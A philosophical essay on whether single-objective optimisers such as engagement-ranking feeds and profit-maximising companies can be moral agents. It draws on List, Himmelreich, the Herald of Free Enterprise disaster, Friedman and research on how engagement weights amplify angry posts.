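# Can a machine that optimises a single objective, such as profit, be a moral agent when it holds great power?

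## What a moral agent is, and what it means to optimise one objective

A moral agent is a being that can judge its own choices right or wrong and act on that judgement, so it can be appropriate to blame it for what it does. Most adult humans are moral agents. Babies and dogs are not, though both can cause harm. Since at least the 1980s, philosophers have argued over whether some organisations, especially companies, are moral agents too. Programs that make decisions without a person checking each one raise the same question. The question matters most when a system pursues one narrow measure of success, such as profit or minutes of use, and its decisions affect many people.

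In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman opens a social media app at eleven at night, meaning to look for five minutes. Engineers have tuned the platform's feed algorithm, the program that chooses and orders each user's posts, to increase the time people spend in the app. Data from her past evenings show that she lingers over local quarrels, so the program fills her screen with them. She puts the phone down at half past one. This happens most nights, and her work is getting worse. If asked, she would say she wishes she had slept. Nobody at the company knows her name or wanted her to be tired.

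Who, if anyone, did wrong? The program picked the posts, but resenting a program seems no more sensible than resenting the rain. The engineers didn't pick any posts. The managers who chose time spent as the target may have believed that people spend time on what they like. She could have put the phone down earlier. It is hard to choose between these answers without distinguishing who did it, who meant it and who is to blame for it.

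### Harm, agency and moral standing

A thing can cause harm without being an agent. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) gives the example of a toaster that burns someone's hand.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List says an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, have states that set goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its representations. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. A moral agent can also judge its choices by moral standards and respond to that judgement. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself.

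| | Can cause harm | Intentional agent | Moral agent | Moral patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | barely, if at all | no | no |
| Dog | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Firm | yes | yes, for List | possibly, for List | no, for List |
| Adult human | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The thermostat is a borderline case. It has a sensor reading and a set temperature, and it switches the boiler on, so on a generous reading it meets List's conditions. Daniel Dennett's well-known test is whether treating a thing as a believer with goals helps to predict what it does. List accepts this as evidence of agency, but not as its definition. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour just as well from its wiring diagram, but we can't predict a dog's as well from a description of its physical workings. A dog that steals a sausage does so because it wants the sausage, but it deserves no moral blame. A person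 who tortures the dog for fun still wrongs it.

The firm has the strangest row. List holds that a suitably organised company could be a moral agent although there is nothing it is like to be a company, which on his view means that nobody can wrong it in its own right. (Whether moral agency itself needs consciousness is a separate dispute.)

The feed algorithm has a model of the woman's habits and a number to raise, and it acts by ordering posts. By List's definition, that makes it an intentional agent, if a narrow one. Formosa and colleagues would disagree. They hold that current AI systems lack even basic agency because they work inside objectives that someone else fixed in advance, whereas a bacterium keeps adjusting itself to survive. But the bacterium did not choose survival as its goal either. Natural selection gave it that goal, so if the bacterium counts as an agent, having a goal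 set by someone else should not disqualify software, at least at this low level. The two do differ in that the bacterium dies when it fails, and people can reasonably disagree about whether agency requires that.

### What optimising one number involves

An objective is the single number that a system's makers build, train or tell it to make as large as possible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the standard formal statement of what it is to optimise one. Slightly simplified:

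$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, r(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ a possible outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ the probability of that outcome if the system takes the action, and $r(o)$ the score that the objective gives to the outcome. For each available action, multiply every outcome's score by its probability and add up the products. The action with the highest total is $a^*$. (Marklund and colleagues choose among policies, meaning complete plans for how to behave, but the arithmetic is the same.)

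Suppose that at eleven o'clock the feed algorithm can show the woman either a quarrel or a message from an old friend. The quarrel has a 70% chance of keeping her for ten more minutes and a 30% chance of losing her at once, so its expected value is seven minutes. The message will keep her for exactly five, after which she will go to bed content. The algorithm shows her the quarrel because seven is more than five. Her sleep doesn't enter the calculation, because $r$ has no term for it.

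Things the objective omits, however important, can still matter, but only to the extent that they affect the objective. Suppose the engineers change the objective to count minutes over the whole week, and a late night makes her use the app four minutes less in the days after. The quarrel now offers a 70% chance of a net six minutes, or 4.2 expected minutes, against five for the message, so the app shows her the message. An observer could mistake this for consideration, but the app would show her the quarrel again if tired people turned out to scroll more.

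Time spent and profit are both measures of outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist. Engineers can instead score the actions themselves, for example by training a system to imitate what people do. Scoring outcomes lets a designer ask for a cure for a disease without knowing how to find one. The drawback is that, because the designer hasn't specified the method, the system may use one that nobody thought to rule out.

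Time spent is also a poor description of what most people want from an evening. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for whether the evening was worth it, which platforms can't count. Engagement is the usual name for the user activity they can count, such as time spent, likes, comments and shares.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens next, with a content feed as one example. The designer cares equally about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Only revenue and engagement quality go into the proxy, because the others are costly or very hard to measure. All four compete for limited attention and screen space, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of their amounts at 100.

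Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The total value is 16 and the proxy is 2. As the program raises the proxy, the total also rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four values are 5. But the proxy is only 10 at that point, so the program continues until revenue and engagement quality are both about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are zero. The proxy is then at its maximum of about 14.1, but the total is also about 14.1, which is lower than it was at the start.

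Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general version, that if the process settles anywhere, every attribute missing from the proxy settles at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the program could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources for something the proxy counts. The result assumes that all the goods draw on one budget and that optimisation runs to the end. Engineers at a real platform stop to check the results and change the measure, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, at least in theory, a human who keeps updating the proxy can end up better off. The theorem is therefore not evidence about any particular feed, but it does make "nobody intended it" a weak excuse for someone who sets a proxy and never checks it.

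A proxy can fail even when it includes the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper, describes a model with a terminal goal that carries a large reward and an instrumental goal that is useful only for reaching it. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent returns to an ordinary state for a long time. If the proxy also rewards being at the instrumental goal, even with a twentieth of the large reward, the policy with the best average score stays there permanently. Opening an app is similarly an instrumental goal when the terminal goal is hearing from a friend.

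Few real systems optimise a single raw count. A program that ranks posts needs one score for each post, but no single measure is good enough, so engineers add several together with weights. Each minute of expected viewing might add 1 point and an expected comment 3, while an expected tap on "hide this" might subtract 10. Rewards for AI agents can also combine several measures. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent whose reward could combine passed software tests, human ratings and a written set of principles.

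A system can therefore track dozens of things and still have a single objective, because fixed weights determine how much of one thing makes up for another. With the weights above, four expected comments outweigh one user hiding the post in disgust. Engineers can add a penalty for lies or cruelty in the same way, and it may do a lot of good. But enough comments could still outweigh that penalty, whereas a person who thinks cruelty is wrong does not usually believe that any number of comments would make up for it.

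### Who is fit to be held responsible

List gives three conditions that an entity must meet to be "fit to be held responsible", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit:

- It is a moral agent: it can make judgements about what is right and wrong, permissible and impermissible, in its choices, and respond appropriately to them.
- It has the information it needs to assess its choices morally, or reasonable access to that information.
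- It has the control required for choosing between its options.

List takes these conditions, perhaps after some fine-tuning, to be necessary and sufficient. Brainwashed people may fail the knowledge condition through no fault of their own. Animals are not moral agents. *Can AI systems have free will?*, a paper from September 2026, makes the related point that an animal may have all the agency needed for free will and still lack the moral cognition needed for responsibility.

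The feed algorithm has a kind of control, since it could have shown the friend's message. It has plenty of information about the user's scrolling but almost none about her sleep. It is not a moral agent at all, because no part of it judges that keeping her up is wrong.

Language models are harder to classify because they routinely produce moral judgements. *Artificial Persons*, published in July 2026, credits frontier models with considerable "normative competence", meaning that they can pick out what matters morally in a new case, and do so more consistently than typical human subjects when the framing changes. It does not say that current systems fully have the capacity in question. *Agency and Architectural Limits*, from February 2026, denies that optimisation-based systems can have it at all. On this view, a model's moral talk is like a recording of courtroom testimony, which may reproduce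 the witness's words exactly but is not answerable to the norms of testimony as the witness is. The paper cites as evidence that these systems' good behaviour breaks down in novel situations, under adversarial pressure and when objectives conflict. People's good behaviour breaks down in those conditions too, so the evidence better supports the claim that the systems are unreliable than the claim that they cannot have the capacity.

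The two papers largely concern different halves of List's condition. An excellent exam answer on promise-keeping is evidence that something can judge. The condition also requires that the judgement affect what the thing does, and the worry is that an optimiser's judgement affects its actions only when this happens to raise the score.

If the program is not to blame, people may be. List holds humans responsible for what an artificial agent does only so far as they have acted as its operator, authoriser or designer. An operator runs the system knowingly, willingly and without coercion. An authoriser permits or provides it, for instance as an owner or regulator. A designer creates it, and List includes manufacturers and policy makers here as well as software engineers. He argues that being part of the causal history isn't enough, just as parents aren't responsible for everything their grown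 children do.

In the woman's case, the designers are the people who wrote the ranking code, and the authorisers are the executives who approved time spent as its target. If they could have foreseen the lost sleep and took no reasonable care to prevent it, the charge against them is negligence, which requires no intention to harm. Under strict liability, an owner or operator pays for the harm even if everyone took care, so being liable doesn't make anyone blameworthy. List suggests such a regime where it is unrealistic to make the system itself a responsible agent.

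Perhaps sometimes nobody is responsible. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, says that a responsibility gap arises if and only if (1) a merely minimal agent, meaning an intentional agent that lacks moral agency, does something; (2) no one is responsible for it; and (3) had a human person done it, that person would be responsible. Condition (1) excludes floods and landslides but, as Himmelreich admits, includes a dog biting a postman, which is one reason to doubt that all gaps are troubling. List loosens condition (2) to "no one else is (fully) responsible", so that a gap can be partial. More recently, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* proposes dividing the concept into the difficulty of finding out who is to blame and a bad distribution of control.

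Whether there are many such gaps is disputed, and Himmelreich is wary of finding them too easily. He imagines an autonomous drone that bombs surrendering soldiers after its commander ordered it to engage only legitimate targets. The commander had no control over that particular bombing, but he did control the risk of a wrongful strike. In Himmelreich's sense, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order he could give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would follow if he gave the order and would not follow if he withheld it.

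The same is true of the risk in the feed. Managers could not have picked out this woman, but they could choose between a feed that keeps some share of users up late and one that doesn't. Himmelreich deals only with control, though. Managers who had no reasonable way to learn how the feed affected people's sleep would still have an excuse under List's knowledge condition.

### Power, and what to ask of each case

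For comparing these systems, power over people has three parts: how many people a system affects, how much it affects each of them, and how easily they can leave or object. These vary separately. A vending machine that keeps the change takes a coin from a few people, who can use another machine. A feed that takes twenty minutes of sleep from each of a hundred million people has a small effect on each person but a large total effect. Müller (2020) was already pessimistic about people's ability to leave or object, writing in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that they could not escape the platforms' data collection while fully carrying on with their life and work, and that those with a complaint often could not identify a legal entity to hold accountable.

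None of the three parts appears among List's conditions. A hurricane affects more people than most companies do, and nobody can challenge what it does, but neither fact brings it closer to being a moral agent. Power could still matter for what designers and authorisers owe to the people affected, and for whether anyone should let a system that fails the conditions hold so much power.

The same questions apply to every case, whether the system is a company, a feed, a pricing program or a chatbot:

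1. Does it pursue goals, or does it only cause effects?
2. Can it judge its choices right or wrong, and does the judgement change what it does?
3. What could it know about the people it affects?
4. What could it control?
5. Which people designed it, authorised it and operated it, and what could they know and control?

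## The business corporation: an older artificial agent built for profit

People made artificial agents with one dominant goal long before anyone wrote software. A trading company has something to maximise, ways to learn about its markets and the means to act on what it learns, and it can outlive its founders. List suggests that organised groups are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people and procedures instead of electronics as the hardware. He also thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of *homo economicus*, the rational and self-interested chooser, better than any human does. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades over whether such a firm can itself be to blame, and they often return to one ferry disaster.

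### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, for Dover with her bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck and she capsized just outside the harbour. Rescue craft arrived within fifteen minutes, according to Douglas, in *Master or Servant*, but 193 people died. (That is also the figure in the British government's record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015). The inquiry's report of September 1987 lists 188 confirmed deaths.)

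The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was supposed to make sure the doors were shut, but he went up to the bridge without seeing it done. The captain couldn't see the doors from there, and the company's standing orders let him assume the ship was ready for sea unless someone told him otherwise. Nobody did. Captains in the fleet had already asked for a warning light on the bridge. One manager replied by asking whether they also wanted a light to show that the storekeeper was awake and sober, and managers ashore turned the request down.

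Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, found fault with all three men on the ship and said a "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. Prosecutors later charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven people, from the assistant bosun up to directors, with manslaughter. The company's lawyers argued unsuccessfully that only a natural person can commit manslaughter. The trial still collapsed in October 1990. The judge told the jury that there was too little evidence against the company and five of the seven people, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, and the prosecution dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

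The company escaped conviction because of the identification doctrine. *R v Great Western Trains Co (1999)*, a note by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, explains that prosecutors had to establish manslaughter against an individual in the company before they could convict the company. That individual had to be senior enough to count as the company's directing mind. The judge in the ferry case saw no evidence that any such person had been negligent, and the rule did not let a jury add up small failures by many people. The rule also defeated the prosecution of Great Western Trains after the Southall rail crash of 1997. English courts first convicted a company of manslaughter in 1994, after four teenagers drowned on a canoe trip, and that company was so small that its managing director more or less was the company. The rule therefore protected large companies best, even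 though a large company, with its committees and manuals, has a better claim to be an agent distinct from its staff.

Parliament changed the test in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation now commits the offence if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care, provided senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Jurors may consider attitudes and accepted practices inside the organisation, which is much closer to what Sheen had described. In *Regina v Lion Steel Equipment Limited* (2012), Gilbart sentenced a company that had pleaded guilty after an employee who went onto a factory roof to repair a leak fell about 13 metres through a skylight. But *Corporate manslaughter and public bodies* (Longfield and Moore, 2016) describes the first prosecution of a National Health Service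 trust for the offence, which ended when the judge directed the jury to acquit.

The Act doesn't settle whether a company is a moral agent, because Parliament can make companies liable simply to protect people. Admiralty courts can likewise arrest a ship over its owner's unpaid bills, even though a ship can't make or break promises.

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, takes the Herald from Pettit as an example of a responsibility gap, but he warns that the existence of undesirable gaps does not show that the group is responsible. He imagines a stampede in a town centre, caused by a freak confluence of pedestrians, in which people are hurt although nobody did anything wrong. No one is to blame, least of all "the pedestrians" as a body. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, go further and call the idea of a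 gap confused, because a bad event doesn't generate a fixed amount of responsibility that someone must bear.

The Herald is also a less clear case than it looks. Several people were careless, including the managers who refused the warning lights despite a foreseeable danger. Part of the apparent gap came from the high legal bar for manslaughter and a rule about whose guilt counted. Any case for also blaming the company has to rest on what kind of thing the company was.

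### How a company can hold a view of its own

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talking about a group's beliefs was only an indirect way of talking about its members' beliefs. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are. That seems right for the working class, but it may not be right for companies, because they have procedures for making decisions.

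Peter French built his account on those procedures in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). Every corporation, he argued, has an internal decision structure. It consists of an organisation chart, which fixes who holds which post and who answers to whom, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's own. If two directors of a ferry company agree over lunch that the ships need door lights, the company has not yet decided anything. It decides to buy the lights when the directors carry a vote for them at a proper board meeting and the purchase fits the company's safety policy. Even if one director voted for the lights because his brother sells them, that isn't the company's reason for buying them.

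French concluded that corporations act intentionally and are therefore full members of the moral community. But acting intentionally is not enough for full membership. Dogs act intentionally without being full members, and a corporation's decision structure could produce decisions without anyone in it asking whether they were right.

List and Pettit added a stronger argument that a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three people own a firm and must decide whether to pay for a remedy for a workplace danger. They agree that the firm should pay if, and only if, the danger is serious, the remedy would work and they can afford it.

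| | Is the danger serious? | Would the remedy work? | Is the cost bearable? | Adopt the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Member B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three members rejects a different premise, so all of them oppose the remedy, yet every premise passes by two votes to one. If the members vote directly on the remedy, they reject it unanimously. The firm is then on record as believing that the danger is serious, the remedy works and it can afford it, while refusing to act. It could not give an injured worker a coherent explanation. The members can avoid this by voting only on the premises and letting the conclusion follow, which List calls the premise-based procedure. The firm then adopts the remedy, and holds that it should, although none of its members thinks so.

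The firm's verdict still depends entirely on its members' views, but not on their views about the remedy. Three other owners who all consider the danger trivial would also oppose the remedy unanimously, and under the same procedure their firm would reject it. The two sets of owners agree about the remedy, yet their firms reach opposite conclusions, so Quinton's translation fails for groups like this. List cites formal results showing that a group usually cannot be rational if it settles each question by looking only at its members' views on that question.

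The same arithmetic can produce a harm. Suppose a ferry company lets a ship sail if and only if a three-person panel finds, by a separate majority vote on each condition, that the weather is safe, the hull is sound and the crew is rested. Each member doubts a different condition, so all three conditions pass by two votes to one and the ship sails. It would be odd to blame any of the members for wanting it to sail, because all three believed it should have stayed in port.

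They are still partly to blame, however, because they accepted the procedure and could have discovered by talking to each other that everyone opposed the result. In real boardrooms somebody usually does notice. The example shows that a firm can hold a view of its own, which is part of what moral agency requires, but it is weaker evidence that firms often do harm for which no person is to blame.

Some apparent gaps also come from too crude a test of individual blame. Suppose five directors vote unanimously against door lights. Each can truthfully say that the lights would have lost without his vote. If responsibility required making a difference, nobody would be responsible for a decision that everyone supported. List discusses a better test, under which a person can be responsible if his contribution was a necessary part of some set of contributions that was enough for the result. Any three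 votes were enough to reject the lights, and each director's vote was necessary to some group of three, so all five can share the blame.

### Profit within the rules

A company's internal procedures could serve any aim. Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of profit as the aim in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, a 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued that a manager is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible while following the basic rules of society, both in law and in ethical custom. In Friedman's view, a manager who cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than is good for the company is spending other people's money. The manager is in effect an unelected official who taxes shareholders, customers or staff and decides how to use the proceeds.

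People often quote the doctrine without its limits, which matter a good deal. Written as a problem of optimisation, it is

$$\max_{a} \; E[\text{profit} \mid a] \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in L \cap C$$

where $E[\text{profit} \mid a]$ is the profit to expect from action $a$, $L$ is the set of actions that the law allows and $C$ the set that ethical custom allows. The manager first rules out every action outside either set, and then chooses the most profitable of those that remain. Unlike a penalty in a feed's score, these limits hold however much profit lies on the other side.

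Suppose a repair to a ship costs £1 million. Without it, there is a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company £50 million in fines and lost business, an average loss of £500,000. A company that counts only money would not make the repair. If an accident would cost it £200 million, the average loss would be £2 million and the same company would pay for the repair, even though the danger to passengers is the same. If the law requires the repair, a company that follows Friedman makes it in both cases.

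A company can obey the law without judging anything to be wrong. Following ethical custom doesn't require moral judgement either, because custom is what the people around the company accept, and they may be mistaken. In a society where slave labour was legal and carried no shame, a company could use slaves and stay within both of Friedman's limits. Friedman left moral judgement to individuals. He allowed that a manager may have duties to his conscience, church or country, may spend his own income on them and may even refuse to work for certain companies. He also wrote that only people can have responsibilities, so he would have denied that the firm itself could be a moral agent.

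Real companies can consider more than profit. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, while having regard to employees, the community, the environment and the company's reputation for high standards of conduct. List observes that many organisations also have compliance departments and ethics committees, through which they can judge what is permissible and act on that judgement. Outsiders can challenge such a company with reasons and receive reasons back, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable".

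An ethics committee is ambiguous evidence, however. The legal theorist John Hasnas, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote, objects to punishing companies because it is unjust to people who did nothing, but he grants that fear of punishment can lead managers to set up compliance programmes. A committee that estimates the likely fine for the finance director is part of the profit calculation. A committee that can stop a project is different, at least if it would stop one that was lawful, lucrative and certain to stay secret. Few outsiders can tell which kind a company has, because wrongdoing usually carries some risk to reputation, so both kinds will often give the same advice.

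If the committee really can stop such a project, profit is no longer the only thing that determines what the company does. A company can respond to moral reasons to the extent that its procedures let those reasons override profit. If its procedures never allow this, it can still respond to fines, boycotts and bad press, sometimes very well, but only as costs.

### What the sceptics say

Manuel Velasquez has argued since 1983 that corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do. His central argument is that an agent is responsible for an act only if it forms the intention and carries it out through its own bodily movements. A company has no body, so people must carry out its acts, and any responsibility lies with people.

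Most of his other objections are about what happens when courts and the public treat a company as guilty. The punishment falls on cleaners, customers and shareholders. The people who did wrong may escape, which leaves others like them little reason to behave better. People may also start to treat the company as a larger being to which they may sacrifice its members, as some theories once treated the state. These are good reasons to be careful about punishing companies, but they don't show that a company can't be responsible. Prosecutors can also charge a company and its directors together, as they did after the Herald.

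The philosopher Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2007 that collective agents are too much at the mercy of their members to be fairly held responsible in their own right. Bhargava and Velasquez compare a company to a man whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he can't help committing a crime. The members put the intention into the company and then carry it out, and the company cannot refuse.

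List would reject the comparison because he sees the members as being like parts of a person's body, not outsiders. The visual cortex and the muscles help produce what a person does, but the person is the one who acts. List thinks this would remain true even if a system that was itself an agent took over the work of the cerebellum. That claim is hard to assess. The person's actions would still be her own if the replacement only did the cerebellum's job, but a replacement with its own plans would look a lot like the neuroscientist.

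The strength of Mäkelä's objection depends largely on how far a company's structure can constrain its members. The objection is strong against a one-man company, where nothing in the structure can stop the owner. It is much weaker against a large company, where a manager who wants to skip an inspection may run into a rule that he didn't write and can't waive, an auditor, and a colleague who refuses to sign.

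Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that neither robots nor collective agents are morally responsible. They say that even a robot with every capacity moral agency requires would lack real autonomy because of the way its engineers gave it its values. Children don't choose their upbringing either, but as they grow up they can usually question what they learned and drop some of it. If that ability is what makes them autonomous, a company has some claim to autonomy too, since its members can change its rules and even its purpose, but a program with a fixed objective has no such claim.

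Bhargava and Velasquez argue that even if a company has all the right capacities, a particular bad outcome may not be its doing. They imagine a mafia boss who intends to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can act, his toddler, mistaking a real gun for a toy, shoots the rival dead. The boss wanted the death and his child caused it, but he didn't murder anyone. A company is likewise responsible for a harm only if its intentions bring about that harm in the right way.

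The Herald is a better example of this than the wedding. Managers considered warning lights and rejected them, and under the company's standing orders, captains were to assume all was well unless they heard otherwise. Both decisions came from the company's ordinary decision-making, and both help explain why nobody on the bridge knew about the doors. These decisions were careless, but nobody at the company intended a ship to sail with its doors open, so the charge against the company would be negligence, as it would be against a careless person.

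Bhargava and Velasquez also object that existing theories leave no room for excusing a company. If a foreign government had planted a saboteur who caused BP's oil spill, BP would surely not be to blame, and they say the theories can't explain why. This objection counts against anyone who blames the company by default whenever no individual is at fault, but it counts less against List, who requires that the company had access to the relevant information and control over its choice. A company that took reasonable precautions and was still sabotaged might not meet those conditions.

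### From companies to programs

If a company can be a moral agent, then moral agency doesn't require a human body or brain, and a suitably built program might have it too. Bhargava and Velasquez think companies are the wrong precedent, because a company consists of human agents and acts through them, whereas a program does neither.

They illustrate this with a program that approves mortgages. A racist programmer builds it, and it turns down applicants in a racist pattern. He later gives up his racist beliefs, but the program goes on exactly as before. They say that if all the members of a racist group had the same change of heart, the group would change too, because its members would begin to remove its racist policies.

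Companies are less flexible than this suggests. Old rules can stay in force for years after everyone has stopped believing in them, and the three owners in the safety example show that a firm's verdict can differ from what every member thinks. Companies still differ from the mortgage program, though less sharply, because members who have changed their minds can notice that an old rule is wrong and do something about it from inside the company. No part of the program can notice such a mistake, so someone outside it has to correct it.

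Perhaps a company can respond to moral reasons only because the people in it can. List replies that it doesn't matter where this capacity comes from, so long as the company as a whole has it. He thinks moral capacity, like agency itself, can be built in more than one way. A program would need a different mechanism, and he describes two approaches. Engineers could write moral constraints into it directly, or they could train it on many examples, such as thousands of traffic situations paired with the morally desirable response. Written constraints are easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write down morality in full. Training may come closer to human judgement, but it makes the program's behaviour harder to predict.

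The reply rebuts the claim that a machine could never be a moral agent because it has no human members. It gives much less support to the claim that any particular machine is a moral agent, and List doesn't say that truly conversable systems already exist. A company's founder starts with people who can already tell right from wrong, and needs only to arrange them so that this ability affects what the company does. The builder of a program has to supply the ability as well as the arrangement.

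A machine's lack of human members can also support the case for holding it responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that a machine's actions can't be blamed on its members, as a company's might be. They therefore think it may be easier to argue for the responsibility of machines directly than by way of companies, though they leave open whether such an argument would succeed. List likewise notes that a company's decisions are made up of what its members think and do, while a program's designers only cause it to be as it is, so the program is further removed from human agency than the company.

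Punishment works less well on machines than on companies. A fine hurts a company's shareholders, who may then demand better safeguards. Bhargava and Velasquez compare punishing a driverless car that has killed someone, for example by putting a virus into it, to shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. Criticising the car may lead to a change in its design, but only because its makers respond to the criticism.

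The difference matters most when a company hands its decisions to a program. Before a bank bought the mortgage program, a clerk might have noticed that she kept refusing families from one part of town. She could have asked her manager about it or declined to sign the next refusal. Many clerks would have done neither. But if a bank can notice that it is doing wrong, it does so partly through people in jobs like hers, and a program that only scores applications does not do that part of the job.

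## How social media feeds rank posts, and what the ranking does to people

A feed algorithm scores hundreds of posts every time somebody opens an app, whereas the bank's mortgage program assesses each applicant once. Nobody checks the order of the posts before the user sees them. People still choose some parts of the calculation, and their share of any blame depends on which parts they choose.

### How a post gets its place

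In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) describes ranking in four stages. First, software removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. It then narrows the remaining posts, possibly millions, to about 500 that might interest a particular user. It scores each one for how engaging she is likely to find it. Finally, it adjusts the order, for instance so that one busy account doesn't fill her screen.

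The objective enters at the scoring stage. For each post, the program predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by their totals. The score of post $p$ for user $u$ is

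$$S(p,u) = \sum_{k} w_k \, P(k \mid p,u)$$

where $k$ stands for an action such as a comment, $P(k \mid p,u)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes it, and $w_k$ is the weight on that action.

In an invented example, a calm post has a 0.10 chance of getting a like from a user, a 0.01 chance of a comment and a 0.01 chance of a share. For an angry post, the chances are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. If all three actions count equally, the calm post scores 0.12 and the angry one 0.11, so the calm post goes higher. If a comment or a share counts ten times as much as a like, the calm post scores 0.30 and the angry one 0.65, so the angry post goes higher even though the posts and the user are the same.

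The angry post would rank first even if the weight were far below ten. If comments and shares are each worth $w$ likes, the calm post scores $0.10 + 0.02w$ and the angry one $0.05 + 0.06w$, so the angry post ranks first whenever $w$ is above 1.25. An engineer who chooses 1.3 instead of 1.2 therefore puts the angry post first without reading either post. The probabilities come from data about what people have done, but someone has to decide how many likes a comment ought to be worth, because records of past clicks can't show that.

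A simplified formula that Brown reproduces gives 1 point for a like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share, plus a term for viewing time. It subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the post is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. Leaving out viewing time, the calm post now scores 0.23 and the angry one 0.37. If the program estimated a 2% chance that the angry post was clickbait, it would subtract 0.20 and the calm post would rank higher. But none of these penalties applies to an angry post that is sincere, accurate and from a real person.

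After the user scrolls, the program compares what she did with what it predicted. If she commented on the angry post, it raises its estimates for similar posts. If the calm post was too far down for her to reach, the program gets no response that could correct a low estimate. People who write posts also learn from the results. A campaigner who sees that his furious posts reach more people than his patient ones has a reason to write more furious posts.

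### Facebook changes its weights

Critics have linked engagement ranking to violence in Myanmar and harm to minors, but the best-known dispute over ranking weights concerns a change Facebook announced in January 2018. The company said its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversations among friends and relatives, over videos and publishers' posts that people consumed passively. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable. The company therefore presented the change as replacing a crude proxy with a better one.

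According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, a plain reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Under those weights the invented calm post would score 0.45 and the angry one 1.35. The newspaper also reported that managers had a less generous motive, which was to reverse a decline in comments and other interactions.

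According to the same reporting, Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage and that publishers and political parties were adapting to it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Staff proposed corrections, and in 2020 the company reduced the boost for posts that its software predicted people would reshare widely, but only on civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the correction if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions.

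The company answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that it employed staff to find and fix problems with its ranking because people will exploit any ranking system. The first point is true, but it doesn't address whether the change made divisions worse. The leaked memos can't settle that either, because a party that has become more hostile has an interest in blaming an algorithm. No published experiment compared the feed before and after the change.

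The documents are much better evidence about what managers knew. In 2018 managers could perhaps say that they had expected more conversation rather than more rage, but that excuse was much weaker once their own researchers had warned them. Facebook had adopted the measure as a proxy for what was good for users, yet the memo shows that by 2020 the company counted a loss on the measure as a reason against a change that staff thought would be good for users.

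### What engagement ranking picks out

Real feeds would favour anger only if angry posts got more of the heavily weighted responses, and the arithmetic alone doesn't show that they do. A feed may also show many angry posts because the user follows angry people, rather than because of the ranking.

Milli and colleagues designed their study to separate these possibilities. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected, for each user, the ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Comparing each person's two sets of tweets showed what the algorithm added beyond that person's own choices about whom to follow.

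The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers for the chronological tweets varied. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the algorithm's tweets, readers felt angrier and somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17), but also slightly happier.

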